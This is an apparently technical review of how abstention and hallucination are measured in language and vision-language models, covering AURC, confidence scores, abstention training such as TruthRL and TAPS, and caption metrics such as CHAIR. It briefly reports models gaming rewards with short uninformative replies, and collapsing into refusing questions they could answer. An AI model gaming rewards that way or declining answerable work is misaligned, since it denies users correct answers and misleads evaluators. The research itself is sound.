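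Some papers rescale AURC to reduce the effect of accuracy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports how much a model's AURC exceeds that of a perfect selector. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) also divides that excess by the gap between random and perfect selection, so 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The model in the table scores 0.38 on this scale.

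The random baseline is worth checking even when a paper doesn't report it. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), one model answered 84.6% of a set of maths problems correctly, so random withholding would have given an AURC of about 0.154. A "coherence" score had an AURC of 0.161, slightly worse than random. A simple yes/no flag did better, at 0.123.

The same paper also points out that it is unclear whether the AURC published in the earlier study it tried to reproduce covers the whole curve. The flag in that study approved 73.7% of the answers and did not rank the rest. Its AURC of 0.311 fits an area that stops at 73.7% coverage, but the figure of 0.068 for a perfect selector is too high for that. An average over part of the curve isn't comparable with an average over all of it, so the reproduction computed both.

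### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. A highly confident error raises the risk at almost every coverage level, including the lowest, where few other answers dilute it. In a test with 1,000 answers, an error on the most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

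This can rank two systems in the wrong order. The two ten-answer models are equally accurate, and the one in the table has the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.75). But it has the worse AURC (0.222 against 0.204), mainly because its third-ranked answer is wrong.

Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where AURC gave a better score to the system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. Much of the difference came from the four most confident of the other system's 446 errors, which were on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC can therefore magnify mistakes in the answer key. This is also a concern for language models, because automated graders sometimes mark right answers wrong.

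Their alternative, the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), replaces risk with wrong answers as a share of all questions. At a single coverage level, random withholding can lower that share, as the random filter did in the 100-question example. But AUGRC averages over every level from 0% to 100%, so a system gains nothing by answering less. If a is the share of answers that are right before any withholding,

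AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

Lower AUGRC is better, and improving either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers it. The formula gives 0.13 for the model in the table and 0.14 for the other, while AURC ranks them in the opposite order. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the top three under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC on five of the six datasets.

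Extra weight on confident errors is sometimes appropriate. Those errors matter to a user who will see only the most confident 10% of answers, although the risk at 10% coverage would be more informative for that user than either area. AUGRC also still combines accuracy and ranking in one number, so a reader who wants to know which improved needs the two reported separately.

### Where the confidence scores come from

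The simplest estimator uses *token probability*, the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the final answer, leaving out any reasoning before it. For an answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4, this is equivalent to 0.6 per token. Adding the logarithms instead gives the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, 0.36, which tends to be lower for longer answers. Both versions also depend on wording. If a model splits nearly all its probability between "Britain" and "the UK", either answer can get a low score, even though both refer to the same country.

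In *self-evaluation*, the model checks its own answer. In one version, P(True), the model is given the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-evaluation with average token probability at equal coverage. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage was 36.9% with average token probability and 27.1% with self-evaluation. With errors capped at 10%, self-evaluation raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. The advantage was smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and a model that gives a misconception as its answer may well also confirm it when asked. Self-evaluation reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, but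 adding the log probabilities reduced it further, to 37.5%.

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Zhang and colleagues draw ten extra answers to each question and group those that mean the same thing. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, a split of seven and three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Lower entropy counts as higher confidence. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from raising the entropy, but the method requires many extra answers and misses errors that the model repeats every time. The score also applies to the question rather than to the answer shown, so a wrong answer can get a low entropy if the extra answers agree on a different one.

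Ties are common too, because ten answers can produce at most 42 different entropy values. This may be why the *Credal Large Language Models* experiments could not lower semantic entropy's coverage to the target. If too many questions share the lowest entropy, no threshold can separate them.

*Probes* look for signs of an error in the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues record the numbers inside the network at the last token of each response and train a small classifier, a logistic regression, to predict from them whether the answer is right. The language model itself doesn't change. A trained probe adds little computation, but the method requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The probe may also need retraining whenever the model changes.

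### Models that set their own coverage

Some developers train a model to write "I don't know" itself. On a given test, such a model produces a single point of coverage and risk rather than a curve, so it has no AURC over the full range. The fair comparison is with the other system at the same coverage.

A confidence estimator can still filter the answers that the trained model gives. Zhang and colleagues tried this and got a partial curve that ended at the model's own coverage, because the model had produced no candidate answers for the questions it declined. If a model declines half of all questions, this method can't measure how it would perform at 80% coverage.

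### Thresholds on new data

In a matched comparison, the researcher sets the threshold after seeing the scores on the test questions, but a system in use needs one fixed in advance. A fixed threshold can work well when new cases resemble those used to choose it. Geifman and El-Yaniv used one half of the CIFAR-10 validation images to choose a threshold for a maximum risk of 1%, then tested it on the other half. Coverage was 78.2% on the first half and 78.6% on the second, where the risk was 0.92%.

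Setting a reliable threshold is harder when the dataset changes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a selector and calibrated its scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The selector beat a simpler filter on both, but on NQ-Open it scored below a system that declined every question. Even a selector that ranks answers well can score badly if its threshold lets through too many wrong ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* measures this problem separately, as the average gap between the risk a threshold was meant to produce and the risk on the test set.

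### Putting an interval on the difference

Risk is noisy when a system gives few answers. At 5% coverage, a test of 1,000 questions leaves 50 answers, and one more error raises the risk by two percentage points. Even with 500 answers from each system, the difference between risks of 10% and 8% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way if the two sets of errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues report no intervals for their matched comparisons. Judging by the percentages, the smallest comparison uses about 250 answers per method.

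A *paired bootstrap* can supply the missing interval. The researcher draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Each question is drawn with both systems' answers and confidence scores. The researcher then matches coverage again within the sample and records the difference in risk. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the test has not shown which system is better. Keeping the two systems' results together accounts for questions that are hard for both.

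The resampling should cover every source of random variation in the results. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) resampled whole videos, since questions about the same video are not independent. One of its tests had only 34 videos. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* resampled both the questions and three training runs, because retraining the same model can give a different result. It also used 99% intervals instead of 95% to account for its five comparisons. Its intervals were for scores at fixed thresholds, but the same approach works at matched coverage.

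The bootstrap breaks down when a system makes no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval for the system's risk has zero width. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial bound, which still works in this case. The bound is the highest true risk that would give at least a small probability δ of seeing so few errors. For no errors in n answers, it is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ at 5%, 50 answers without an error are compatible with a true risk of up to 5.8%, and a single error raises that to 9.1%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 answers without an error, which at 5% coverage means a test of about 6,000 questions.

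## Splitting a gain into better answers and better abstention

*Abstention training* teaches a model to write "I don't know" itself. It also changes the answers the model still gives, so even at matched coverage, part of the gain may come from those changes rather than from better abstention.

### Three ways to train a model to decline

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked a model every training question and compared its answers with the reference answers. It then trained the model to give the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a variant, the expression of uncertainty replaced the answer.

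In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a version with "I don't know" labels. They drew 256 replies to each question and made "I don't know" the target reply if all 256 were wrong. These labels describe the model before training, so they can go out of date as the model changes.

Their own method, TruthRL, needs no labels of this kind. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the model is trained to raise its net score. For comparison, they trained models with a reward that gave −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B on four question sets, without documents to consult.

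| Training | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 27% |
| "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 46% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 59% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 29% |

TruthRL gave nearly twice as many right answers as the model trained on labels, with about the same number of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the model getting better at recognizing which questions it can answer. But TruthRL also rewards right answers, and the accuracy-only reward raised the share of right answers too, so some of the gain may have come from that part of the reward. Because the rows of the table differ in coverage, they can't show how much of TruthRL's gain came from abstaining well.

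*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed reward for abstaining is fragile. Like TruthRL, the methods it studied score each reply relative to the other replies to the same question. When few replies are right, abstaining easily scores above the average. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and at least 0.5 for abstaining, Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate on maths problems rose to 100% during training. When most replies are right, abstaining scores below the average, so training discourages it. Qwen3-8B, which is much better at maths, hardly ever abstained.

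The second pattern is less of a fault than Zeng and colleagues suggest. By their formula, training discourages abstention when the share of attempted answers that are right exceeds the abstention reward. An abstention reward is supposed to have this effect. With a reward of 0.5, for example, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

UCPO replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the current mix of replies. Right and wrong answers compete only with each other, and an abstention gets γ times the credit of a right answer, where

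γ = P_w/(P_u + P_w) × (1 − P_u) − P_r/(P_r + P_w) × P_u

and P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and abstaining replies. If two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two abstain, γ is about 0.42, so training encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five abstaining, γ is −0.35 and training discourages it. Groups that lack either a right or a wrong answer play no part in training.

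### Following each answer through training

Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a gain by tracking what happens to each of the starting model's answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 wrong. After abstention training, it declines to answer 50 of them.

| Original answer | Right after training | Wrong after training | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
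| Wrong | 5 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 | 100 |

Training corrected five wrong answers and made two right ones wrong, for a net gain of three. Abstention removed another 40 errors. That leaves 60 − 3 − 40 = 17 errors in 50 answers, a risk of 34%.

The general formula comes from the same subtraction. Let N be the number of questions, r0 the starting model's share of wrong answers and c the coverage after training. The number of errors left is

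r0 × N − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld.

Dividing by the cN questions still answered gives the risk:

r(c) = r0/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans measures *answering ability* as the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis measures *distinguishing ability* as the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. In the example, G_ans is 3/50 = 0.06 and G_dis is 40/50 = 0.80, so the risk is 1.20 − 0.06 − 0.80 = 0.34.

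A G_dis of 80% is only 20 points above what withholding at random would score here, because 60% of the original answers were wrong. A good filter on the starting model might choose what to withhold better than the trained model does. If it also withheld 50 answers, 42 of them wrong, it would leave 18 errors and a risk of 36%. The trained model's risk is still two points lower, because its better answers reduce risk by six points and its worse choices of what to withhold add four.

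The arithmetic is exact, but it measures changes in the model's responses, which can differ from changes in what it could answer correctly. Training might have enabled the model to answer one of the 40 questions that it first got wrong and later declined, yet the formula would still count that abstention as a success. If training made the model unable to answer a question it had previously gotten right, declining would be appropriate, but the formula would count it as a mistake.

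Zeng and colleagues ran a similar check on UCPO, using a model trained only for accuracy in place of the starting model. This model got 46.02% of the multiple-choice questions that the UCPO model had declined right, against 73.48% on the full set. About 54% of the declined questions would therefore have produced wrong answers, roughly twice the share expected if the UCPO model had declined questions at random. The abstentions were far from arbitrary, but they also lost many right answers, some of which would have been lucky guesses.

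### Where TruthRL's advantage came from

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, without documents to consult. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, they trained a TruthRL model and compared it with filters on the starting model, set to the same coverage as the TruthRL model.

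TruthRL's average G_dis was 84.29%. The filter based on average token probability had 59.47%, and self-evaluation had 74.84%. Semantic entropy, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, had 84.64%, slightly more than TruthRL. A filter doesn't change the answers, so its G_ans is zero. TruthRL's G_ans was positive in all nine combinations and averaged 5.07%. On average, TruthRL's whole advantage over semantic entropy, the best of these filters, therefore came from better answers.

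Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA is a typical case. TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for semantic entropy. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points, while slightly worse choices about what to withhold raised it by 0.2. If token probability had been the only filter tested, TruthRL would have seemed much better at abstaining, because token probability's G_dis was 43.75%, barely above the roughly 40% that random withholding would have scored.

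Qwen3-8B on PopQA is an important exception to the averages. When coverage is low, the factor (1 − c)/c magnifies small differences in G_dis. After TruthRL training, the model answered only 20% of the questions, so each point of G_dis changed risk by about four points. TruthRL trailed semantic entropy by one point of G_dis and gained only 1.19 points from better answers. As a result, the trained model's risk was 31.5%, higher than the filtered starting model's 28.5%.

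### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, a model trained only to answer well should match TruthRL once it has a good filter. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The training reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A confidence estimator is then used to select which answers to show.

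At matched coverage, TAPS with a probe as the estimator had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons (the nine combinations at three abstention rewards each), and its risk was 1.49 points lower on average. On Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, TAPS had the lower risk in every comparison, by an average of 5.05 points. All ten losses were on the two models without built-in reasoning, where its risk was 0.30 points higher on average. With semantic entropy instead of a probe, the overall lead shrank to 0.17 points. TAPS is therefore competitive with TruthRL, but clearly better only on the reasoning model.

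R-Tuning and UCPO did worse, trailing TAPS with a probe by an average of 8.1 and 9.4 points respectively. Both had a higher average risk than even the untrained starting model with semantic entropy. For UCPO, this was partly a test on unfamiliar kinds of questions, because Zeng and colleagues had developed it on maths and multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama. A new probe trained on the updated model avoided most of this loss, so it is the safer choice for filtering answers.

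Abstention training may still add something that TAPS lacks. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, but TAPS was better near TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA, the two performed nearly the same.

### Why changing the reward barely changes coverage

A developer who wants a more cautious model might raise TruthRL's reward for abstaining. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention reward of −0.5 should make the model answer whenever it is at least 25% sure. A reward of 0 raises that threshold to 50%, and a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%, so coverage should fall as the reward rises.

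Coverage hardly changed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the questions at the three abstention rewards. Coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, when it should have fallen. In a test of Qwen2.5 with smaller steps between rewards, the model answered nearly everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and further increases in the reward had little effect.

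Part of the explanation is how the training method scales its rewards. It subtracts the average reward of the replies to a question, then divides by their standard deviation. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group of G replies contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's scaled score is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the intended penalty. With five replies, as in Zhang and colleagues' training, that is +2 or −2. A penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer should make a model answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but when answers are this rare, the scaled scores set the threshold at 50%.

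The same arithmetic applies to any group with only two kinds of reply. If three replies are wrong and two abstain, each wrong answer gets a scaled score of −0.82 and each abstention gets +1.22, whether the abstention reward is −0.9 or 0. The size of that reward matters only when right answers, wrong answers and abstentions all appear in the same group. This is consistent with the sudden drop between −1 and −0.9, since any reward above −1 separates abstentions from errors. A direct test would vary TruthRL's abstention reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

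Che and colleagues also describe a more severe failure, in which a model stops answering altogether. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question. The training signal that changes p is proportional to p(1 − p), so it almost vanishes once p is near zero. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this does little to raise p at that point because its effect is also proportional to p(1 − p).

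Collapse into abstention requires three conditions: answering everything loses points on average, the model uses the same mechanism to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, and it can abstain during training. Training on hard questions then lowers the answer rate on easy ones too. In three training runs by Che and colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering 500 questions that the model could answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

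TruthRL's models did not collapse like this and still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL's penalty is only 1, and that its original training data may not have made answering everything a losing strategy. TruthRL's coverage can also change with the reward. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents, abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7% at the same three rewards. With documents, more groups may contain all three kinds of reply, which would give the size of the reward more influence.

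Che and colleagues' remedy resembles TAPS. The model answers every question during training and reports its confidence, and a threshold applied afterwards determines which answers are shown. The reward depends on both the answer and the accuracy of the reported confidence. If it depended only on the latter, a model could increase its reward by giving a bad answer and reporting low confidence. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy on its easier questions.

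### Forcing an answer

Another way to separate knowledge from caution is to forbid abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used this test on a method called Binary RAR. During training, a second model compares each reply with web documents. The reply gets a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a right answer. A penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the trained model from always declining. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model got the reward by giving short, uninformative replies.

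On PopQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2% after training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while abstentions rose to 55.2%. Accuracy over all questions fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%. If the original model had answered the same share of questions as the trained model, chosen at random, it would have got only about 10% of all questions right, so the trained model was better than chance at choosing which questions to answer.

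Chen and colleagues then told both models to give their best guess every time. Accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it was 48.2% and 48.8%. Training had added or removed little knowledge, which suggests the gain came from better abstention. This is the opposite of the TruthRL result. The rewards may explain the difference, because TruthRL rewards a right answer more than an abstention and Binary RAR does not.

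The forced answers also give a rough measure of how well the model chose which questions to decline. On PopQA it got 18.0% of all questions right when it could decline and 20.6% when it couldn't. Answering the 55.2% of questions it had declined therefore added about 2.6 points. Roughly 95% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with about 80% if the model had declined questions at random.

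This subtraction assumes that the instruction to guess doesn't change the other answers, which may not be true. On GPQA, the same calculation implies that only 17% of the withheld answers would have been right, although blind guessing among four options gets 25%. Either some answers to the attempted questions changed, or chance affected the totals.

Forcing a model to answer helps show whether it declines questions it could answer. This method identified the collapsed model in Che and colleagues' experiment, where abstention was unrelated to whether the model could answer. But total accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If forced accuracy is about 20% both before and after training, the answers may be unchanged, or training may have corrected ten and broken ten others. Researchers have to compare the forced answers question by question to tell these cases apart. Even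 then, training a model to decline may make its forced guesses worse, so forced accuracy can understate how many questions it could answer.

### How far the finding extends

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about TruthRL depends partly on the starting models. G_ans averaged about 6% for Qwen2.5 and Llama but only 3% for Qwen3-8B. A model already trained extensively for accuracy may have less left to gain, and its choices about abstention would then matter more. The training and test questions also came from the same collections, so some of the corrected answers may reflect practice with a familiar type of question more than new knowledge. The starting model's prompt required an answer, while TruthRL's allowed "I don't know", and that change could itself have altered some answers.

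The judge is a smaller concern. Zhang and colleagues compared its grades with human labels on 300 replies and found 91% agreement. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, the judge gave no credit for an answer that people considered right, so the published risks are probably too high. These errors were about equally common for the starting model, the accuracy-trained model and TruthRL, at eight or nine per 100 replies, so they should largely cancel in comparisons. But 100 replies per model are too few to rule out a difference in error rates as large as TAPS's average lead of 1.49 points.

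Evidence from larger models is inconclusive. Zeng and colleagues tested UCPO on Qwen3-32B, where it raised accuracy on attempted multiple-choice questions from 76.88% with prompting alone to 87.07%. They didn't compare the two at the same coverage, so the gain could have come from better answers, better choices of which questions to attempt, or simply more abstention.

Access to documents could also change the balance, because a model can then learn to read its sources better without storing new facts. With retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's share of right answers on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6%, even though abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. Withholding can't add right answers, and the original model had declined few questions, so most of the gain in right answers probably came from better answering. Training with the accuracy-only reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but also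 more wrong ones (39.5%, against 19.4% for TruthRL). Wei and colleagues did not test that model with a filter, so their results don't show whether TAPS would also match TruthRL when documents are available.

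## CHAIR and recall in image captions

A model describing a picture rarely declines outright. If it is uncertain whether there is a bench in the background, it can leave the bench out, and nothing in the caption shows that it was omitted.

### How CHAIR checks a caption

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). CHAIR uses photographs from COCO, a large collection in which people have outlined and labelled objects from 80 categories and written reference captions.

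A program splits each generated caption into words and turns plurals into singulars. It then uses a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 categories, so "player" becomes "person". It handles two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. An object mentioned in the generated caption counts as present if it is among the image's COCO labels or if the same procedure finds it in a reference caption. Any other object counts as hallucinated.

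CHAIR needs both COCO's object labels and the reference captions because each includes objects that the other misses. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "tables". The captions leave out objects that people didn't bother to mention. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the measured hallucination rate rose because the program counted objects that were in the image as hallucinations.

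CHAIR has two versions, and lower is better for both:

per-object CHAIR = absent objects named / all objects named

per-caption CHAIR = captions naming at least one absent object / all captions

Rohrbach and colleagues call the second version "per-sentence" because the captions they studied were single sentences. Current models often write a paragraph, which researchers usually count as one caption.

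Rohrbach and colleagues use a pair of captions to show why captioning needs a separate test for false objects. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. CHAIR finds three objects in this caption, a person, a phone and a bench, so the per-object score is 33% and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both the per-object and per-caption measures. CIDEr, an older score that measures similarity to the reference captions, rated the caption with the bench higher, 0.87 to 0.54. But the second caption stops just where the first goes wrong, so CHAIR can't show whether the second model recognised that there was no bench or simply wrote less.

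### Why shorter captions score better

Suppose an image contains 10 objects from the list, and a caption names 8 objects, 2 of which are not in the image. Its per-object CHAIR is 2/8, or 25%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A shorter caption that names only 4 of those 6 correct objects has a per-object CHAIR of 0, a perfect score, but its recall is 40%.

Per-caption CHAIR is even more sensitive to length, because a caption counts as hallucinated if any object it mentions is false. If each mention is false with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a caption with 8 mentions has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of containing at least one false object. With 4 mentions, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. Precision is 90% on average in both cases.

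Length doesn't change the expected per-object score in that calculation, but it usually does in real captions, because false objects tend to appear late. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, plotted where true and false objects appeared in captions of 300 COCO images. True objects became rarer and false ones more common as the captions went on. Both declined in roughly the last tenth, where the model tended to finish with general remarks about the atmosphere.

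Suppose each of the first four object mentions in a caption has a 5% chance of being false and each of the last four a 15% chance. Dropping the second half of the caption cuts the expected per-object CHAIR from 10% to 5% and the chance of at least one false object from 57% to 19%, even though the model is no better at recognising objects.

Some errors late in a caption seem to result from earlier errors, not just from length. Peng and colleagues sampled several versions of a caption's second sentence, checked them with an object detector and kept one without a false object. In the sentences that followed, false objects became less common and true ones more common. A method that prevents the first error can therefore lower CHAIR without shortening the caption.

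### Recall, F1 and AMBER

Reporting object recall next to CHAIR exposes a caption that has only become shorter. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is 1 minus per-object CHAIR. The table gives the scores for four captions of the image with 10 objects.

| Caption | Per-object CHAIR | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
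| 6 true objects, 2 false | 25% | 60% | 67% |
| 4 true objects | 0% | 40% | 57% |
| 5 true objects | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 6 true objects | 0% | 60% | 75% |

CHAIR gives the last three captions the same perfect score. F1 is lowest for the shortest caption and highest for the one that drops only the errors. But F1 is the same for the original caption and the caption with 5 true objects, so it can stay unchanged even when a model starts saying less.

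F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which won't suit every reader. Rohrbach and colleagues note that captions are summaries and don't have to list everything. They cite a film-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than specific detail. They also cite a study of visually impaired people, some of whom preferred correct captions and others more complete ones. A blind user who relies on captions to cross a room may well be better off with a caption that names 4 objects correctly than with one that names 6 correctly and adds 2 that aren't there.

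AMBER, a benchmark whose captioning part has 1,004 images, measures omissions directly. *Attention Reallocation* (Tu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AMBER's four measures. AMBER's version of CHAIR is the share of named objects that are absent from the image. "Cover" is recall, the share of annotated objects that the caption names. "Hal" is the share of responses with any hallucination, and "Cog" measures how often a model names absent objects that people would also be likely to imagine in the scene.

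Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that handles images and text, to prefer sentences without false objects. On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 8.4% to 2.9% and Hal from 35.5% to 14.6%. They did not report Cover, AMBER's recall measure, so these results don't show how many true objects the captions lost or gained. In a separate check on 300 descriptions, GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's captions slightly more detailed, at 8.32 out of 10 against 8.21. This is evidence against a large loss of detail, but a detail rating is a weak substitute for a count of true objects.

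### What a fixed object list misses

CHAIR ignores everything outside its 80 object categories. In the caption "A man in a hat flies a red kite near a stone tower", it checks only the man and the kite. It doesn't check the hat, the tower, the kite's colour or what the man is doing, so a model could invent all of these without affecting its score. A model could also improve its score by replacing a risky word with one outside the 80 categories.

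Recall based on the same list also ignores objects that aren't on it. A caption that correctly describes the hat and the tower gets no credit for them, so a model can drop such details without lowering its recall. AMBER has its own object lists, but any fixed list has this limit.

Annotation errors can also count against detailed captions. If a small background object has no label and no reference caption mentions it, CHAIR counts a correct mention of it as a hallucination. This may affect long captions more, because they are more likely to mention minor objects.

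Software that detects objects of any kind can replace the list, but it makes mistakes too. Peng and colleagues used two such detectors to build their training data and ignored objects that only one of them detected. A third detector they tried, OmDet, often reported objects that weren't in the image. Other benchmarks use yes-or-no questions about particular objects instead of captions.

### Precision gained at the cost of recall

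*Visual Attention Never Fades* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured precision and recall for four existing methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. OPERA penalises patterns that suggest the model is relying too heavily on a few earlier words, and can go back and choose again. VCD compares the model's predictions for the image with those for a distorted copy. Volcano has the model criticise and revise its first caption. PAI increases the model's *attention* to the image, meaning the weight the image gets when the model computes the next word. It also compares the resulting predictions with those made without the image.

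Jung and colleagues also tested their own method, SPARC. They asked for detailed descriptions of 500 randomly chosen COCO images and repeated the test five times. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Per-caption CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 54.0% |
| OPERA | 84.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 55.7% |
| VCD | 83.2% | 77.5% | 80.3% | 57.9% |
| Volcano | 87.6% | 77.8% | 82.4% | 46.2% |
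| PAI | 90.6% | 72.4% | 80.5% | 34.9% |
| SPARC | 87.7% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 51.5% |

Jung and colleagues conclude that existing methods gain precision by giving up recall. That is true of Volcano and PAI, but OPERA and VCD lost some precision as well as recall.

PAI shows the tradeoff between fewer false objects and lower recall most clearly. If each object counts once per caption, the unmodified model named about 79 true objects and 14 false ones for every 100 listed objects in the images. With PAI, it named about 72 true objects and 7 false ones. PAI removed about one true object for every false one, whereas deleting mentions at random would have removed more than five, so PAI was much more selective. But cutting off the ends of captions should also do better than random deletion, because false objects tend to appear late.

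SPARC was the only method that raised recall, and it had the highest F1. On per-caption CHAIR alone, however, PAI would look clearly best, because it cut the score by 19 points while SPARC cut it by less than 3. Jung and colleagues explain that SPARC's effect builds up as the caption gets longer, so it does less to prevent early errors, and a single early error is enough to make a caption count as hallucinated.

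PAI and SPARC differ in how they increase attention to the image. Jung and colleagues found that, in 3,000 captions, the share of attention going to the image fell as the text grew longer. Boosting attention to every part of the image counteracts this but also strengthens whatever the model is already focusing on. With this uniform boost, the pattern of attention changed less from word to word, which may be why the captions named fewer objects.

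SPARC instead compares the attention each part of the image receives with that part's recent average. Whenever attention to a part exceeds that average by more than 150%, SPARC multiplies the part's influence by 1.1. The increases accumulate, so a part selected ten times has about 2.6 times its original influence.

When its strength is set higher, SPARC gains precision but loses recall, as PAI does. With a multiplier of 1.12 instead of 1.1, its precision was about the same as PAI's, and its recall fell slightly below the unmodified model's. Its recall was still higher than PAI's, so at roughly equal precision SPARC left out fewer of the objects in the images.

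Human judges saw the same pattern. Jung and colleagues sampled 100 captions of images from IIW-400, a set with very detailed reference descriptions, and asked people which of two methods had better precision and which had better recall. SPARC beat the unmodified model on both. It had better recall than the uniform attention boost but slightly worse precision. This supports the claim about attention boosting, but the judges did not evaluate OPERA, VCD or Volcano.

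CHAIR also misses some odd descriptions in SPARC's captions. One caption describes a sleeping cat as "wearing a blue pillow on its head", and CHAIR checks for the cat but not the pillow.

### Preference data that teaches brevity

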